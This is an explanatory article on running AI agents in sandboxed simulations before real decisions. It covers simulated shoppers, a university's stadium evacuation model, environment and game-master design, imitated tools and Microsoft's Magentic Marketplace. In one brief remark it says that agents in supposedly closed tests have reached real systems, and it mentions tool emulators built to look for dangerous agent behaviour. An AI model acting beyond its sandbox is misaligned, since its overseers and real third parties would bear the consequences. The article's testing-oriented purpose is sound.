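# Simulating interacting AI agents in a sandbox to inform real decisions

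## What a sandboxed agent simulation is and what makes an action simulated

A sandboxed agent simulation is a computer experiment in which AI agents act out a situation inside a closed program, so that someone facing a decision can see how it might unfold before acting. For example, a retailer can try a price on simulated customers, and a company can watch an AI assistant handle invented invoices before giving it access to real ones.

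A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Given a description of a customer in front of a shelf, it produces something such a customer might do. An agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and sees the result. The environment is the program that holds the state of the simulated world, such as who has how much money and what is on the shelf, and works out what each action changes. A sandbox is an environment with a boundary, meaning a set of technical limits on what can enter or leave. A run is one complete simulation from start to end. The principal is the person or organisation that wants the answer and will decide what to do with it. The report is whatever leaves the sandbox for the principal to read, from a single number to full transcripts.

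Security engineers use "sandbox" to mean a restriction on what an untrusted program may access, while AI researchers also use it for simulators and supervised trials. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, object that using one name for all of these gives a reviewer little basis for judging the evidence. Their definition requires isolation, monitoring, a way to intervene and a record of what happened, so a simulator that keeps no records would not qualify.

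### One cycle, from question to decision

A clothes shop that sells trousers for $16 a pair might want to know what would happen at $18. The question has to be about something countable, such as pairs sold per day at each price.

The next part is the environment, which for the shop might hold the stock, the price tags, each customer's budget and a list of permitted actions such as buying or leaving. *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulated world in which agents compete for water, separates this part cleanly from the agents. Its server keeps the state, the clock and the rules, and generates no decisions. Each agent requests an observation and must return one action within a fixed time. If it misses the deadline, the server records a wait. An operator who has stored the actions and the random seed can replay a run exactly, even though the language model might answer differently if prompted again.

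Huang and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing*, built a shop's simulated customers from the sales records of the clothing chain H&M. They grouped real customers by age, purchase frequency, usual price paid and favourite category, and turned the 50 largest groups into personas, short descriptions of the person a model is meant to represent. They then asked the model GPT-5-mini how likely each persona was to buy a given pair of trousers at each of several prices. In their sample exchange, the model gave a persona aged 25 to 34 who usually paid about $19 to $23 a 0.95 chance of buying a pair of jeans at $11.99 and a 0.64 chance at $19.99.

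Most people who look at a pair of trousers do not buy it, so those raw answers are far too high. Huang and Wang therefore corrected them against past sales. In their model N people see the product, and each buys with probability

q(p) = Σₖ αₖ · σ(a + b · log(qₖ(p) / (1 − qₖ(p))))

Here qₖ(p) is the language model's answer for persona k at price p, αₖ is that persona's share of the people who see the product, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The shares can add up to less than 1 because some people would not buy at any price. A negative a lowers every answer, and b widens or narrows the differences between them. N, a, b and the shares come from the sales records.

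These personas answer once and don't interact with each other. This is about the simplest form of the practice, and strictly speaking the personas aren't agents. A fuller version lets customers come back, haggle or talk to each other. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (2025) places such shoppers in a simulated world and varies a shop's discounts. Cost is rarely the obstacle to running these simulations. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), which simulates encounters between a seller and a buyer, reports a cost of roughly $0.002 to $0.20 per encounter, depending on the model.

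The shop can therefore run the simulation many times at each price, and it should, because a model's answers vary. But more runs don't fix a bad set-up. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked a model about 40 grocery products at 11 prices each, 50 times per price. Average demand first rose with the price and then fell, whereas in a similar survey of about 1,000 people, demand fell as prices rose. The results differed because the prompt left other details unspecified. When the researchers raised the price, the model's answers also implied that the customer had paid more last time and that the rival product cost more, so the product hardly seemed more expensive by comparison. Stating in the prompt that the experiment varied the price improved the results for every model they tried.

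For the shop, the report might be a spread of likely daily sales at each price. The decision stays with the principal, and it can depend on more than the average. Huang and Wang note that the price with the highest expected revenue may not be the one that does best when sales are poor. On 40 products they had kept out of the fitting, the corrected model's forecast error was 0.94, a real but small improvement on the 0.99 of a more conventional statistical model given the same pictures and descriptions. Their pricing test is weaker evidence because they scored the chosen prices against a demand model they built themselves, and nobody can observe what H&M would have earned at prices it did not charge.

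Simulations of price rises also call for caution, because the customers who leave matter most and simulations may misrepresent them. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 sales conversations held by a Chinese matchmaking service. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers were weighing the offer 75% of the time and the real ones 45%. The simulation matched eventual buyers almost exactly but was inaccurate for people who did not buy.

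### Where the practice comes from

Simulated societies are much older than language models. Around 1970 the economist Thomas Schelling placed two groups on a grid and had each member move if too few of its neighbours belonged to its own group. Quite mild preferences produced sharply divided neighbourhoods. In the 1990s, Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's Sugarscape extended the idea to agents that gather and trade resources. In these simulations, called agent-based models, a programmer wrote every rule of behaviour by hand. Wargames relied on human players instead. From the 1820s Prussian officers moved pieces over maps while an umpire ruled on the results. The players could invent their own tactics, but a game was slow to play and hard to repeat. Agents built on language models can also act without a script, and they can run through the same scenario many times.

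Most later work refers to the small simulated town in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). The town had 25 agents, each with a one-paragraph biography, running on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Every agent kept a written log of its observations. Before each decision, the software scored the log entries for recency, importance and relevance, and passed the highest-scoring ones to the model. Two or three times a simulated day, the model also generated general conclusions from the log, which were stored too. An agent acted by producing a sentence, such as one stating that Isabella Rodriguez was checking her emails, which the software turned into movement on the map. The researchers gave Isabella the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the agents spread the invitation through conversation, and five turned up at the café.

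Park and colleagues tested whether the agents' behaviour was believable, which is a lower standard than whether any real town would behave that way. This distinction matters more as the method has grown. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method from a single town to societies of a million agents, and Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) describes three companies that sell simulated publics, one of them founded by the Stanford researchers behind the town. Hyodo (2026), in *Minimal Local Simulation Foundations for LLM- and VLM-Driven Agents*, recommends using such simulations to find hypotheses and rehearse possibilities, not as a substitute for evidence about people.

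### What an agent can stand for

What counts as a good agent depends on what it represents, and there are four main possibilities.

The shop's customers are members of the public, so the agents together should behave as the population does. *Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over* (Kwok, 2025) describes how Sadegh Shirani and Mohsen Bayati gave 20,000 agents profiles from US census data and replayed a 2010 Facebook experiment on voting reminders. A reminder that showed friends who had voted raised turnout by 3.9% in the simulation, compared with about 0.4% in the real experiment. The simulation got the direction of the effect right but made it about ten times too large. That is accurate enough for choosing between two messages, but not for deciding whether either is worth paying for.

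An agent can also play an opponent, such as a competitor, an enemy commander, or a hacker attacking a copy of a company's network. Being resourceful matters more in this role than behaving typically, because a defence that holds against an average attacker may fail against a skilled one.

A delegate is an agent that speaks for a real party to a deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees told its AI model Claude what they wanted to sell or buy, and agents then haggled for them. A delegate has to serve one person's wishes, so behaving like people in general doesn't help if it gets that person's wishes wrong.

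Finally, the agent may stand for an AI system that its owner plans to deploy later. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing such systems with imitation tools, including ones for deleting records and transferring money, before granting access to the real ones. The model under test is the same one that will later do the work, so the environment is the part that has to be faithful to reality. *AI in a vat* (2025) considers all the simulated worlds that a given agent could not tell apart, and has the designer choose among them according to the purpose of the test.

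### Three tests of a simulated action

An action is simulated if it changes only state inside the sandbox, the operator can reset that state without leaving a trace elsewhere, and nobody outside relies on what happened.

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier 200 pounds. It does so through a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and its inputs, such as pay(200, "GBP", "supplier"). The software around the model then carries out the call, and the same text can have different effects depending on what that software connects to. If it connects to a mock ledger, it subtracts 200 from one row of a file and adds 200 to another, and the operator can restore the file afterwards. If it connects to a bank, the supplier receives the money and may already have started preparing the order.

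Payment companies separate test charges from real ones in this way. The payment processor Stripe explains in *Testing use cases* that the access key in a developer's code determines whether a charge is a test or moves money. Viewing the sandbox on Stripe's website has no effect on the code. With a test key, no card network processes the charge, and the developer can delete the data. GOV.UK Pay, the British government's payment service, separates test and live payments similarly. Its guide *Go live* advises keeping the first live payment small because the card will be charged.

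Whether an action is simulated doesn't depend on what the agent believes or says. An agent can empty a real account while believing it is in an exercise, and agents in supposedly closed tests have reached real systems. If the ledger is a mock, the agent can't damage it for real, even if it believes the money is real. Calling an environment a sandbox also doesn't guarantee that every action in it is simulated. Stripe's older test mode, for example, shares some settings with the live business, so changing settings there can alter the real service, even though a test charge moves no money. The three tests therefore apply to each action separately.

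Resetting an action is also a stricter requirement than reversing it. A shop can refund a real payment of 200 pounds, but the refund is a second real payment, and the customer has been without the money in the meantime.

### A message that someone reads, and a deal that someone keeps

Suppose the same simulation sends an email that says, "We have taken 200 pounds from your account." Stripe does not email customers from a sandbox by default, but a developer can choose to send them a receipt or an invoice. *Test your integration*, another GOV.UK Pay guide, permits real email addresses in manual tests but requires mock ones in automated tests. If the email goes to a real customer, the payment is still simulated, but the email is real. It sits in an inbox that the operator cannot reset, and the customer may well call her bank. If it goes to a colleague who is expecting it, nobody relies on it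 and no harm follows, but the email is still real because it has left the sandbox.

Agreements are harder, because one can become real without anything crossing a technical boundary. Anthropic ran its employee market four times in parallel, in four Slack channels, and no human approved any deal. In Run A the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them. Deals in the other three runs served only as data. Anthropic had promised the participants beforehand that it would honour one market, and that promise, rather than anything the agents said, made a deal in Run A real as soon as two agents closed it.

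Employees could read Run B in Slack alongside Run A, and nobody told them which run counted until they had completed a survey at the end. Someone who saw in Run B that her agent had sold her bicycle might reasonably have started looking for a new one. Anthropic never meant to honour that sale, but while she had no way of knowing this, the sale arguably failed the reliance test.

If a principal reads a simulated agreement, likes it and signs a contract on the same terms, the signature is the real act and the agreement in the sandbox remains simulated. Whether a court would enforce a deal struck by two agents is a separate question, and Anthropic's view is that the legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf do not exist yet. People running such a simulation would do well to write down, before the first run, which results anyone has promised to honour.

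Handing over the report is always a real action, even if every payment stayed in the mock ledger and every email went to a mock address. The report is meant to leave the sandbox, the principal asked for it in order to rely on it, and its reader cannot unread it. If a manager reads that most simulated customers would pay $18 for the trousers and changes the price tags to match, real customers are charged $2 more. If a competitor also sees the report, it may change the market it was meant to predict.

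## Choosing a question that a simulation can answer

Some questions suit an agent simulation much better than others, and a principal can usually tell which before anyone builds an environment. A suitable question meets three conditions. Someone can check part of the answer against something observable. The principal could survive or reverse a decision based on a wrong answer. The alternatives, such as a trial, a survey or an expert's advice, would be slower, more expensive or unethical.

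The clothes shop's question about an $18 price passes the first two tests easily. The shop knows how many pairs it sold at $16, so it can check whether its simulated customers buy about as many at that price. If $18 turns out badly, it can return to $16. But the shop may not need a simulation. If it has several branches, it could charge $18 in one of them for two weeks and count the sales, which would be better evidence. A simulation makes more sense when there are hundreds of products to price, or when the shop has to order its stock months before customers see it.

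### Applying the tests

It helps to choose a question about a situation that has an ordinary version people can watch. The simulation should have to reproduce that version before anyone relies on its results for something rarer. People don't need to be able to check the whole answer, since there would then be little reason to simulate. Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, describe 16 months spent building an evacuation simulation with a university's emergency officials. They conclude that the effort is most likely to be worthwhile when the ordinary situation recurs, the officials have the power to change something, and everyone can discuss the outcome in practical terms. Their examples include staffing during transport disruptions and allocating hospital beds in predictable busy periods. They think long-term climate adaptation, national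 security strategy and policy on online misinformation are poor candidates, because these often lack a stable situation to observe and no single team controls the main decisions.

This kind of check is still needed when simulations agree with each other. Qu's *No Humans Were Harmed in the Making of This Paper*, a prize essay from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommends repeating a simulation with several language models and argues that similar results are very likely valid. That seems too generous, because different models learn from much of the same text and can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that a result is true. A second model can still show that a result depends on the choice of model.

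The essay's own examples show that a question can pass one test and fail another. Qu recommends simulation for experiments that would be infeasible with people, and for preliminary trials to find new research directions. One example is halving the number of H-1B visas, which allow skilled foreigners to work in the United States. A real experiment would disrupt many lives, which is a good reason to look for an alternative. But the effects on wages, universities and birth rates would take years to appear, and a government that acted on a wrong answer could not undo the harm done in the meantime.

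Another of Qu's examples, the rules that match pupils to schools, is more promising. Parents sometimes rank schools tactically instead of by real preference, and economists would like to know how parents would respond to new rules. If a school system keeps the rankings that parents submit, researchers could first check whether simulated parents reproduce them under the existing rules. The parents' real preferences would still be hard to check, because the rankings may not reflect them.

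A fair cost comparison includes people's time as well as the bill for the model. Qu cites a 2023 experiment that produced the equivalent of a survey of more than 2,000 people for $29, but that figure covers only the model. The university project involved five officials and a research team, who met every two to six weeks during its active phases, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that many institutions could not spare the time. If the question is simple, an afternoon with an experienced crowd-safety adviser might be better value.

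### Exploring and predicting

A decision-maker can use a simulation to look for something everyone might have missed, or to predict how many people will do something. The prediction needs much more evidence to support it, because people can often verify an overlooked possibility without the simulation.

*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up project with the same university team, let officials change the evacuation simulation while it was running. One official noticed, for example, that agents who needed a ramp were crossing the whole stadium because only one accessible exit was available. The team had not raised this problem in its earlier discussion exercises. A plan of the stadium is then enough to confirm the problem, which would exist even if the agents walked at the wrong speed or chose their exits for unrealistic reasons.

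A forecast has no such independent support. A predicted evacuation time of 14 minutes depends on how fast the agents walk, how long they hesitate and whether they obey instructions, and an error in any of these can make it wrong. Simulated people match real ones well on some tasks and badly on others, so the principal needs evidence that this particular figure is accurate.

Ranking several options falls in between. If every agent walks a fifth too fast, all the evacuation times will be too short, but the best exit plan may still rank first. The ranking fails when an error favours one option. For example, if real people avoid an exit they have never used and simulated people don't, the simulation will exaggerate the benefit of opening a new exit.

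An exploratory simulation can suggest problems that don't exist, which wastes some of the principal's time. It can also miss real ones, so a set of runs without trouble is no reason to stop looking. Li and colleagues state that WhatIf is for exploring and criticising plans, and that nobody should treat its output as a forecast or a final recommendation. This is easy to forget when the output is a precise number, so it helps if the principal writes down beforehand what kind of answer the simulation is meant to give.

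### The version that nobody could check

The university project began in May 2024 with interviews of the officials responsible for emergency planning, crisis communication and social media. They usually discussed improvements to the previous year's plan, sometimes with the police over a map. One complained that these exercises assume a "blank human", with everybody behaving the same way. The officials knew about conventional crowd models but did not use them, and they did not promise to use this simulation either.

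In the interviews, the officials worried that students would misread official messages and spread the mistakes online. So the first version, which they saw in October 2024, had 100 agents playing students who received a lockdown announcement. Each agent read the messages that reached it and chose to do nothing, spread information or leave. An agent that spread information wrote a message in its own words, which the software delivered to a random 70% of the agents. The researchers could also add a misinformation warning to every message and compare the results with and without it.

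The officials agreed that rumours were important but doubted that this simulation would help. One official explained that the team could get hardly any social media data from past emergencies, and that some of the important conversations took place in private channels or among people overseas. With nothing to compare the simulated rumours to, nobody could tell whether 70% was a sensible figure or whether the agents misunderstood announcements the way students do.

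The officials considered a simulation useful only if they could compare its behaviour with their experience, their records or something they could go and watch. Li and colleagues call this requirement the "validation filter". The officials and researchers decided to ask instead how to evacuate the stadium during the annual graduation ceremony. Thousands of people attend the ceremony, and the officials already watch the crowd from an operations centre.

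### From 500 agents to 13,000

The officials saw the first simulated evacuation in early April 2025, with 500 agents, all playing students, in a simplified stadium. One official immediately asked about people with disabilities, who might need an exit with a ramp. The team also complained that the simulation lacked aisles, volunteer coordinators to direct the crowd and the wording of a real announcement. Li and colleagues found that such complaints brought out knowledge that the interviews had not, because the officials often recognised an important detail only when they saw a simulation without it.

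By late April the simulation had 3,000 agents, a recognisable stadium and the university's own evacuation message for severe weather. One official noticed that the crowd jammed well before reaching the exits, because students heading for distant exits ran into each other. This helped the team think about where to place its coordinators. The team also used recordings of the simulation to train the coordinators before the ceremony.

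In May the researchers attended the real ceremony, which had no emergency, and filmed people leaving. More than half of the crowd were relatives or friends of the students, but the simulation had left families out. Many students went to find their guests afterwards, and the worst congestion formed near the family seating. The coordinators had therefore trained with recordings that lacked the main cause of that congestion.

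The researchers then rebuilt the simulation with nearly 13,000 agents, about as many people as were in the real crowd. Of roughly 2,900 students, 2,000 came with one to eight relatives or friends, 800 were in groups of fellow students, and 128 were alone.

In this version, a language model decides where an agent goes and ordinary code moves it there. The software gives the model, GPT-4.1, a written description of what the agent can perceive: its location in the stadium, the people nearby, the distance to each of the four exits and any advice from a coordinator. An agent with companions also sees their group chat. It replies with a message to the group and, if it has decided where to go, one of twelve destinations. Eight of these are places inside the stadium, such as the family areas, where the group can meet and discuss what to do next. An agent without companions only picks a destination.

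The code then moves the agent in a straight line and slides it around any obstacles. On a map 2,400 pixels wide, most agents move 24 pixels per round, and those with limited mobility move 16. An agent keeps its full speed with up to four others close by and slows down as more crowd around it. If it passes within 50 pixels of a coordinator who recommends a different exit, its group has a 50% chance of stopping to reconsider.

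These numbers matter because the officials wanted to know how long an evacuation would take. The language model affects that time by choosing destinations, but the researchers wrote the rules that determine walking speeds, the effect of crowding and the influence of coordinators.

### Three proposals

In June 2025, three of the officials watched the new version simulate a crowd leaving the stadium after an ordinary ceremony and judged that it matched their experience. One said it had reproduced the 20 minutes the real crowd took to leave. The team was now willing to simulate emergencies.

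In August the researchers simulated severe weather and bomb threats, varying the announcements, coordinator positions and exits. They compared the options by the time 80% of the agents took to leave, a threshold the officials already used. Opening an unused exit in the north-western corner cut that time by 23.0% in the severe weather scenario. The exit was close to where students and families got in each other's way. Opening it also helped in the bomb scenario, unless the bomb was nearby. An official suggested another exit behind the stage, but it did less well in the simulation and the team dropped it.

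Moving the coordinators, one of the first things the officials had wanted to try, made little difference. That result may depend on the one in two chance that a group listens. Li and colleagues use the same figure in WhatIf and describe it as an assumption informed by reviews of evacuation research. If real crowds follow coordinators more readily, the coordinators' positions could matter more.

The 80% threshold also has a weakness. In a crowd of 13,000, it doesn't measure how long the last 2,600 people take, and people with limited mobility are likely to be among them. A change could therefore improve the result without helping anyone who needs a ramp.

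The work led to three proposals. The officials adopted two: to train coordinators to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat is confined to one place, and to use different procedures for different kinds of emergency. They sent the third, the new exit, for a formal feasibility study, which the university requires for changes to its infrastructure. They also pointed out that the local police take command during a bomb threat or a shooting, which limits what the team can change on its own.

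This was a sensible way to divide the proposals. The university can revise a training course after a poor rehearsal, and experienced officials could defend both adopted changes without the simulation. A new exit is harder to reverse, and the argument for it relied much more on a simulated number.

### How far trust in a calm exit carries

The evidence that the simulation matched reality is fairly thin, consisting largely of officials comparing the simulation with recordings and with their memories of past ceremonies. The researchers had also used the May ceremony to correct the simulation, which partly explains why it resembled that ceremony. Predicting the next year's ceremony would be a fairer test. The simulation could also produce the correct total of 20 minutes because its errors cancel out, for instance if the agents walk too slowly but hesitate too little.

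The officials could also compare the simulation only with crowds leaving calmly under ordinary conditions. Nobody has observed this crowd during a bomb threat, so the emergency results are an extrapolation, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer, or compare their simulation with a conventional crowd model, which might have led to the same choice of exit at much lower cost.

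Simulations are most valuable for events that are hard to observe, yet officials trust them only in familiar situations. Li and colleagues reply that trust can grow in stages, a process they call a "trust bootstrap". The officials they observed first accepted the routine movements and the layout of the stadium, then added one uncertainty at a time, such as a different exit or a storm. This is a reasonable account of how the officials came to trust the simulation, but it doesn't show that their trust was justified. The researchers themselves warn that people may overlook errors as their trust grows.

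The argument works best for whatever stays the same in an emergency, such as the width of the aisles and where families sit. The case for the north-western exit depends heavily on such facts, so the calm ceremony gives it some support, at least if people walk out in reasonable order. But a calm ceremony provides almost no evidence about how people respond to fear, or whether they leave at once or look for their relatives first. In the bomb scenario, some agents hurried to an exit while others tried to find their families, which is plausible, but nobody knows whether the proportions are right.

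The later work on WhatIf shows when the trust can fail. When the officials simulated a gunman in the stadium, the agents gathered in orderly groups. One official found this unrealistic, questioned the agents, and learned that they were waiting for their group to agree before moving. The same group discussion had helped make the ordinary exit after a ceremony realistic, because families do look for each other then. To save time, WhatIf uses a smaller model and calls it less often, which may have made the problem worse. The official's view is also a judgement, and the team had no recording of a similar attack in its stadium to check it against.

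Some of the remaining doubts would be fairly easy to reduce. If the university builds the north-western exit, it can time how long 80% of the crowd takes to leave an ordinary ceremony with that exit open. Li and colleagues suggest using drills to see whether coordinators who trained with the simulation behave differently. Neither test would show what happens in a real attack, but if people ignored the new exit on a calm day, that would be a good reason to distrust the 23% figure.

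## Building the environment: state, actions and rules

In the stadium simulation, a language model chose where people went, but the evacuation time also depended on walking speeds and crowding rules that the researchers had set. Anyone who builds an environment makes many such choices, and a principal needs to know which ones affect the result.

### What the environment stores and what agents may do

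A builder starts with the state, the set of facts that the program keeps outside the language models. The state should include everything the principal wants to measure, so the clothes shop needs a running count of sales as well as its stock and its customers' budgets. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) calls such quantities "grounded variables". If an agent tries to spend more than it has, the environment can block the action and send the agent a message that it was invalid. If the money existed only in the conversation, an agent could spend the same $20 twice without anyone noticing.

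The program should also keep a history of how the state changed. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated video platform with 48 types of action and 23 types of event. The program records every event in a log that it can add to but never edit. Language models do only certain jobs, such as writing captions, and must answer in a fixed format. To test a new recommendation rule, the operator replaces the old one and keeps the rest of the starting state the same. Any difference in the results then comes from the new rule or from chance, and repeated runs can separate the two.

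The next step is to list the permitted actions. A short list makes the results easy to count, but it also rules out some behaviour in advance. If the shop's customers can only buy or leave, the simulation cannot show them waiting for a sale. With a more open list, agents may attempt things that the environment cannot handle. *AgentDynEx* (Ma, Sahni and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated students who tried to submit their homework through an online portal that did not exist. The researchers worked around this by telling the students to announce that they had finished.

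### Who sees what, and who moves first

Agents should know only what their real counterparts would know. If the software put the whole log into every prompt, a buyer could read the seller's lowest acceptable price before haggling. In Concordia, a Google DeepMind simulation library introduced by Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, the environment writes a separate observation of an event for each agent that witnessed it, and none for the others.

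The order of moves matters for similar reasons. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates markets with four sellers and four buyers. The sellers all set their prices at the same time, so none can undercut a price it has already seen. Each buyer then sees all four prices and either approaches one seller or leaves the market for a fixed payoff of 1.6. If the sellers had moved in turn, the last one could have undercut the others, and the prices might have reflected the order of play more than the sellers' strategies.

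A later version of Concordia offers three timing schemes. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) matches them to different situations. Simultaneous moves suit a market where traders submit orders together, turns suit a conversation, and letting agents act at any time suits social media. Designers of wargames face the same choice. It is usually best to copy the timing of the real situation, even if another scheme is easier to program.

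### Game masters in code and game masters played by a model

The environment then has to work out what each action does. Concordia calls the part that does this the game master, after the player who describes the world and rules on what happens in tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons. An agent writes what it intends to do, for example "Alex makes breakfast". The game master checks this against the state, writes a sentence describing what actually happened, updates any grounded variables and sends out the observations. It also settles conflicts, such as two customers reaching for the last pair of trousers.

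When a language model plays the game master, it draws the event from a probability distribution:

eₜ ~ p( · | f(zₜ), aₜ)

Here aₜ is the action the agent attempted, zₜ is the current state of the world, f turns that state into text for the prompt, and eₜ is the resulting event. The model draws the event at random, so the same action in the same state can have different results. Code can give the same result every time, but only for actions the programmer foresaw. Most coded shops couldn't handle a customer who offers to swap a jacket for the trousers, but a model could do so easily.

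A model can also forget or contradict what it has already established. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested six models as game masters in 100 story worlds based on film plots. A second model played a character who kept testing the limits of the story, for instance by trying to skip ahead. After every turn, further model calls compared the game master's response with a list of established facts and plot rules, and the run ended at the first confirmed conflict. The best game master, GPT-5.2, completed 20 turns without a conflict in 42% of runs. In 40% to 68% of runs, depending on the model, the game master contradicted an established fact, for example by having someone walk through a locked door.

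This was a hard test, because most simulated customers don't set out to break the story and most simulations don't have a plot to protect. Newer models than GPT-5.2 are also now available. But even a 4% chance of a conflict per turn would spoil more than half of all runs by turn 20, if the risk were the same on every turn.

*Orchestrated Reality* (2026), which proposes a design for game worlds run by language models, attributes much of the drift to letting models assert any change to the world unchecked. Its remedy is to keep the state in files that an operator can inspect, copy and replay. Concordia allows a similar compromise, since each part of its game master can combine ordinary code with calls to a model. For the shop, code could handle the money and stock while a model interpreted unusual requests. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), which uses Concordia to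 recreate psychology experiments, the game master works within fixed scenes that specify the location, the other characters and any planned events.

How much freedom to give the game master depends on the simulation's purpose. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues point out that a game master that bends the rules for a good story may undermine the consistency that a realistic simulation needs.

United Nations University's *Democratizing Generative Agent-Based Simulation for Sustainable Development Goals* estimates how much code a scenario needs, based on the examples supplied with Concordia. A simple scenario with four agents needs about 350 lines of Python, and one with seven agents and detailed memories needs 1,000 to 1,300. Scenarios with their own game rules, scoring and several variants can exceed 2,000 to 7,000 lines. For the two smaller kinds, the university has built a web form that replaces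 the code. People who cannot program can then run simulations, but they may accept default settings without noticing that these affect the result. An AI model can also write much of the code, but someone still has to check that the rules match the real situation.

### Tools whose answers a model makes up

If the agent stands for an AI assistant that will later use real software, the environment also has to imitate that software. *ToolEmu* (2023) used GPT-4 to simulate tools by reading each tool's description and making up a plausible response to each call. This let researchers look for dangerous behaviour without building every tool. *GTM* (2025) trained a model specifically to imitate tools, so that agents in training would not have to wait for real services.

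A simulated tool can also fail on demand, so testers can study a specific failure that might take a long time to occur on a real computer. One prompt in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space and specifies that an installation must download normally, then fail while unpacking.

The Qwen Team also measured how closely models can imitate seven kinds of environment, including web search and command lines. They recorded real responses, asked models to predict 2,170 of them, and had GPT-5.2 score each prediction against the original. A model the team had trained for this task scored highest overall, with 58.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.4 with 58.3. The best score for tool calls was 70.1, but the best for web search was only 37.8, which is unsurprising because a model's training data can't include a page that changed yesterday. Predictions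 scored best on format and consistency and worst on factual accuracy, which is a problem for reviewers because a wrong answer in the right format is hard to spot.

Errors matter more when later answers build on them. If a simulated bank invents an account, the agent may try to pay money into it, and the next response has to treat the account as real. To prevent this, *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes keeping a separate record of the state, which can contain only facts that were there at the start or that an authorised tool call created. Conversations produced this way scored 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding invented facts. *SynthTools* (2025) similarly has a model check each call for mistakes before answering from stored information.

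A test can still be useful when its tools are imperfect. In *Gecko* (2026), a model judged whether agents had completed their tasks. It recognised 96.7% of successes when the agents used real tools and 91.3% when they used imitations, so the imitations made some successes look like failures. It caught 87.5% of failures in both cases, so the imitations did not hide more of them. The judge was a larger problem than the imitations, since it passed one failure in eight even with real tools.

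If a tool's exact behaviour matters, code or recordings are safer. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tests coded copies of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark against 50 real interactions, half of them failures. The coded copies drew on observations of the real tools and reproduced the server's specific error codes, while imitations based only on the documentation returned generic error messages. *Firefly* (2026) replays stored responses from real services, and 78.9% of the responses its agents received were exact copies. A model handles the other calls and rejects those that differ in meaning from every similar stored call. With replay, an agent that tries something new may get an error where the real tool would have worked.

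### One purchase in the Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which models play the customers and the businesses, while ordinary code runs the market. One sample customer, Alice Babel, wants crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.

Before trading begins, every agent registers with the server, receives an access key and asks which actions are available. Alice's agent then sends a search query, and the server returns the names and descriptions of restaurants. The agent doesn't yet know their prices or whether they meet all of Alice's requirements. It picks some that look promising and sends them text messages, perhaps to ask about the live music.

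Each restaurant's agent has information about that restaurant's menu and facilities. It can reply with another text message or send an order proposal, which lists the items, quantities and prices in a fixed format. Alice's agent has to request new messages to see these replies. To accept a proposal, it sends a payment message with the proposal number and a payment method. The server returns a transaction number, and the purchase is complete. The payment is simulated and involves no real bank or restaurant.

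The researchers score each purchase from the customer's point of view:

U = V × F − P

V is what a suitable meal is worth to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items. P is the price paid, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If the flautas cost $11 on average, a suitable meal is worth $22 to Alice, and she gains $12 by paying $10 for it. If the restaurant has no live music, she loses $10. This strict rule makes purchases easy to compare, though few real diners would consider such a meal worthless.

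### Which results depend on the design

Bansal and colleagues used markets of two sizes, one with 33 customers and 99 businesses and the other with 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were fictional, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

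With ideal search, the server gave each customer's agent the three best matches, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total score. Every model did worse with a more realistic keyword search, which returned results in pages of ten, though the stronger ones still did better than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items. These agents could evidently choose well from a good shortlist but had more trouble finding the right businesses.

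Raising the limit on listed results from 3 to 100 lowered the total score by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The limit also changed which model looked better. According to Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a shorter account of the same project, Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 1,800 to GPT-4o's 1,550 with 3 results, but about 600 to GPT-4o's 1,450 with 100. A company choosing a shopping assistant could therefore pick either model, depending on a setting that a report might not mention.

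The most striking result was that agents favored the first business to make an offer. They accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely took the third, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller in at least one case. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. The exact ratios also deserve little weight, because the rates Microsoft lists are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model.

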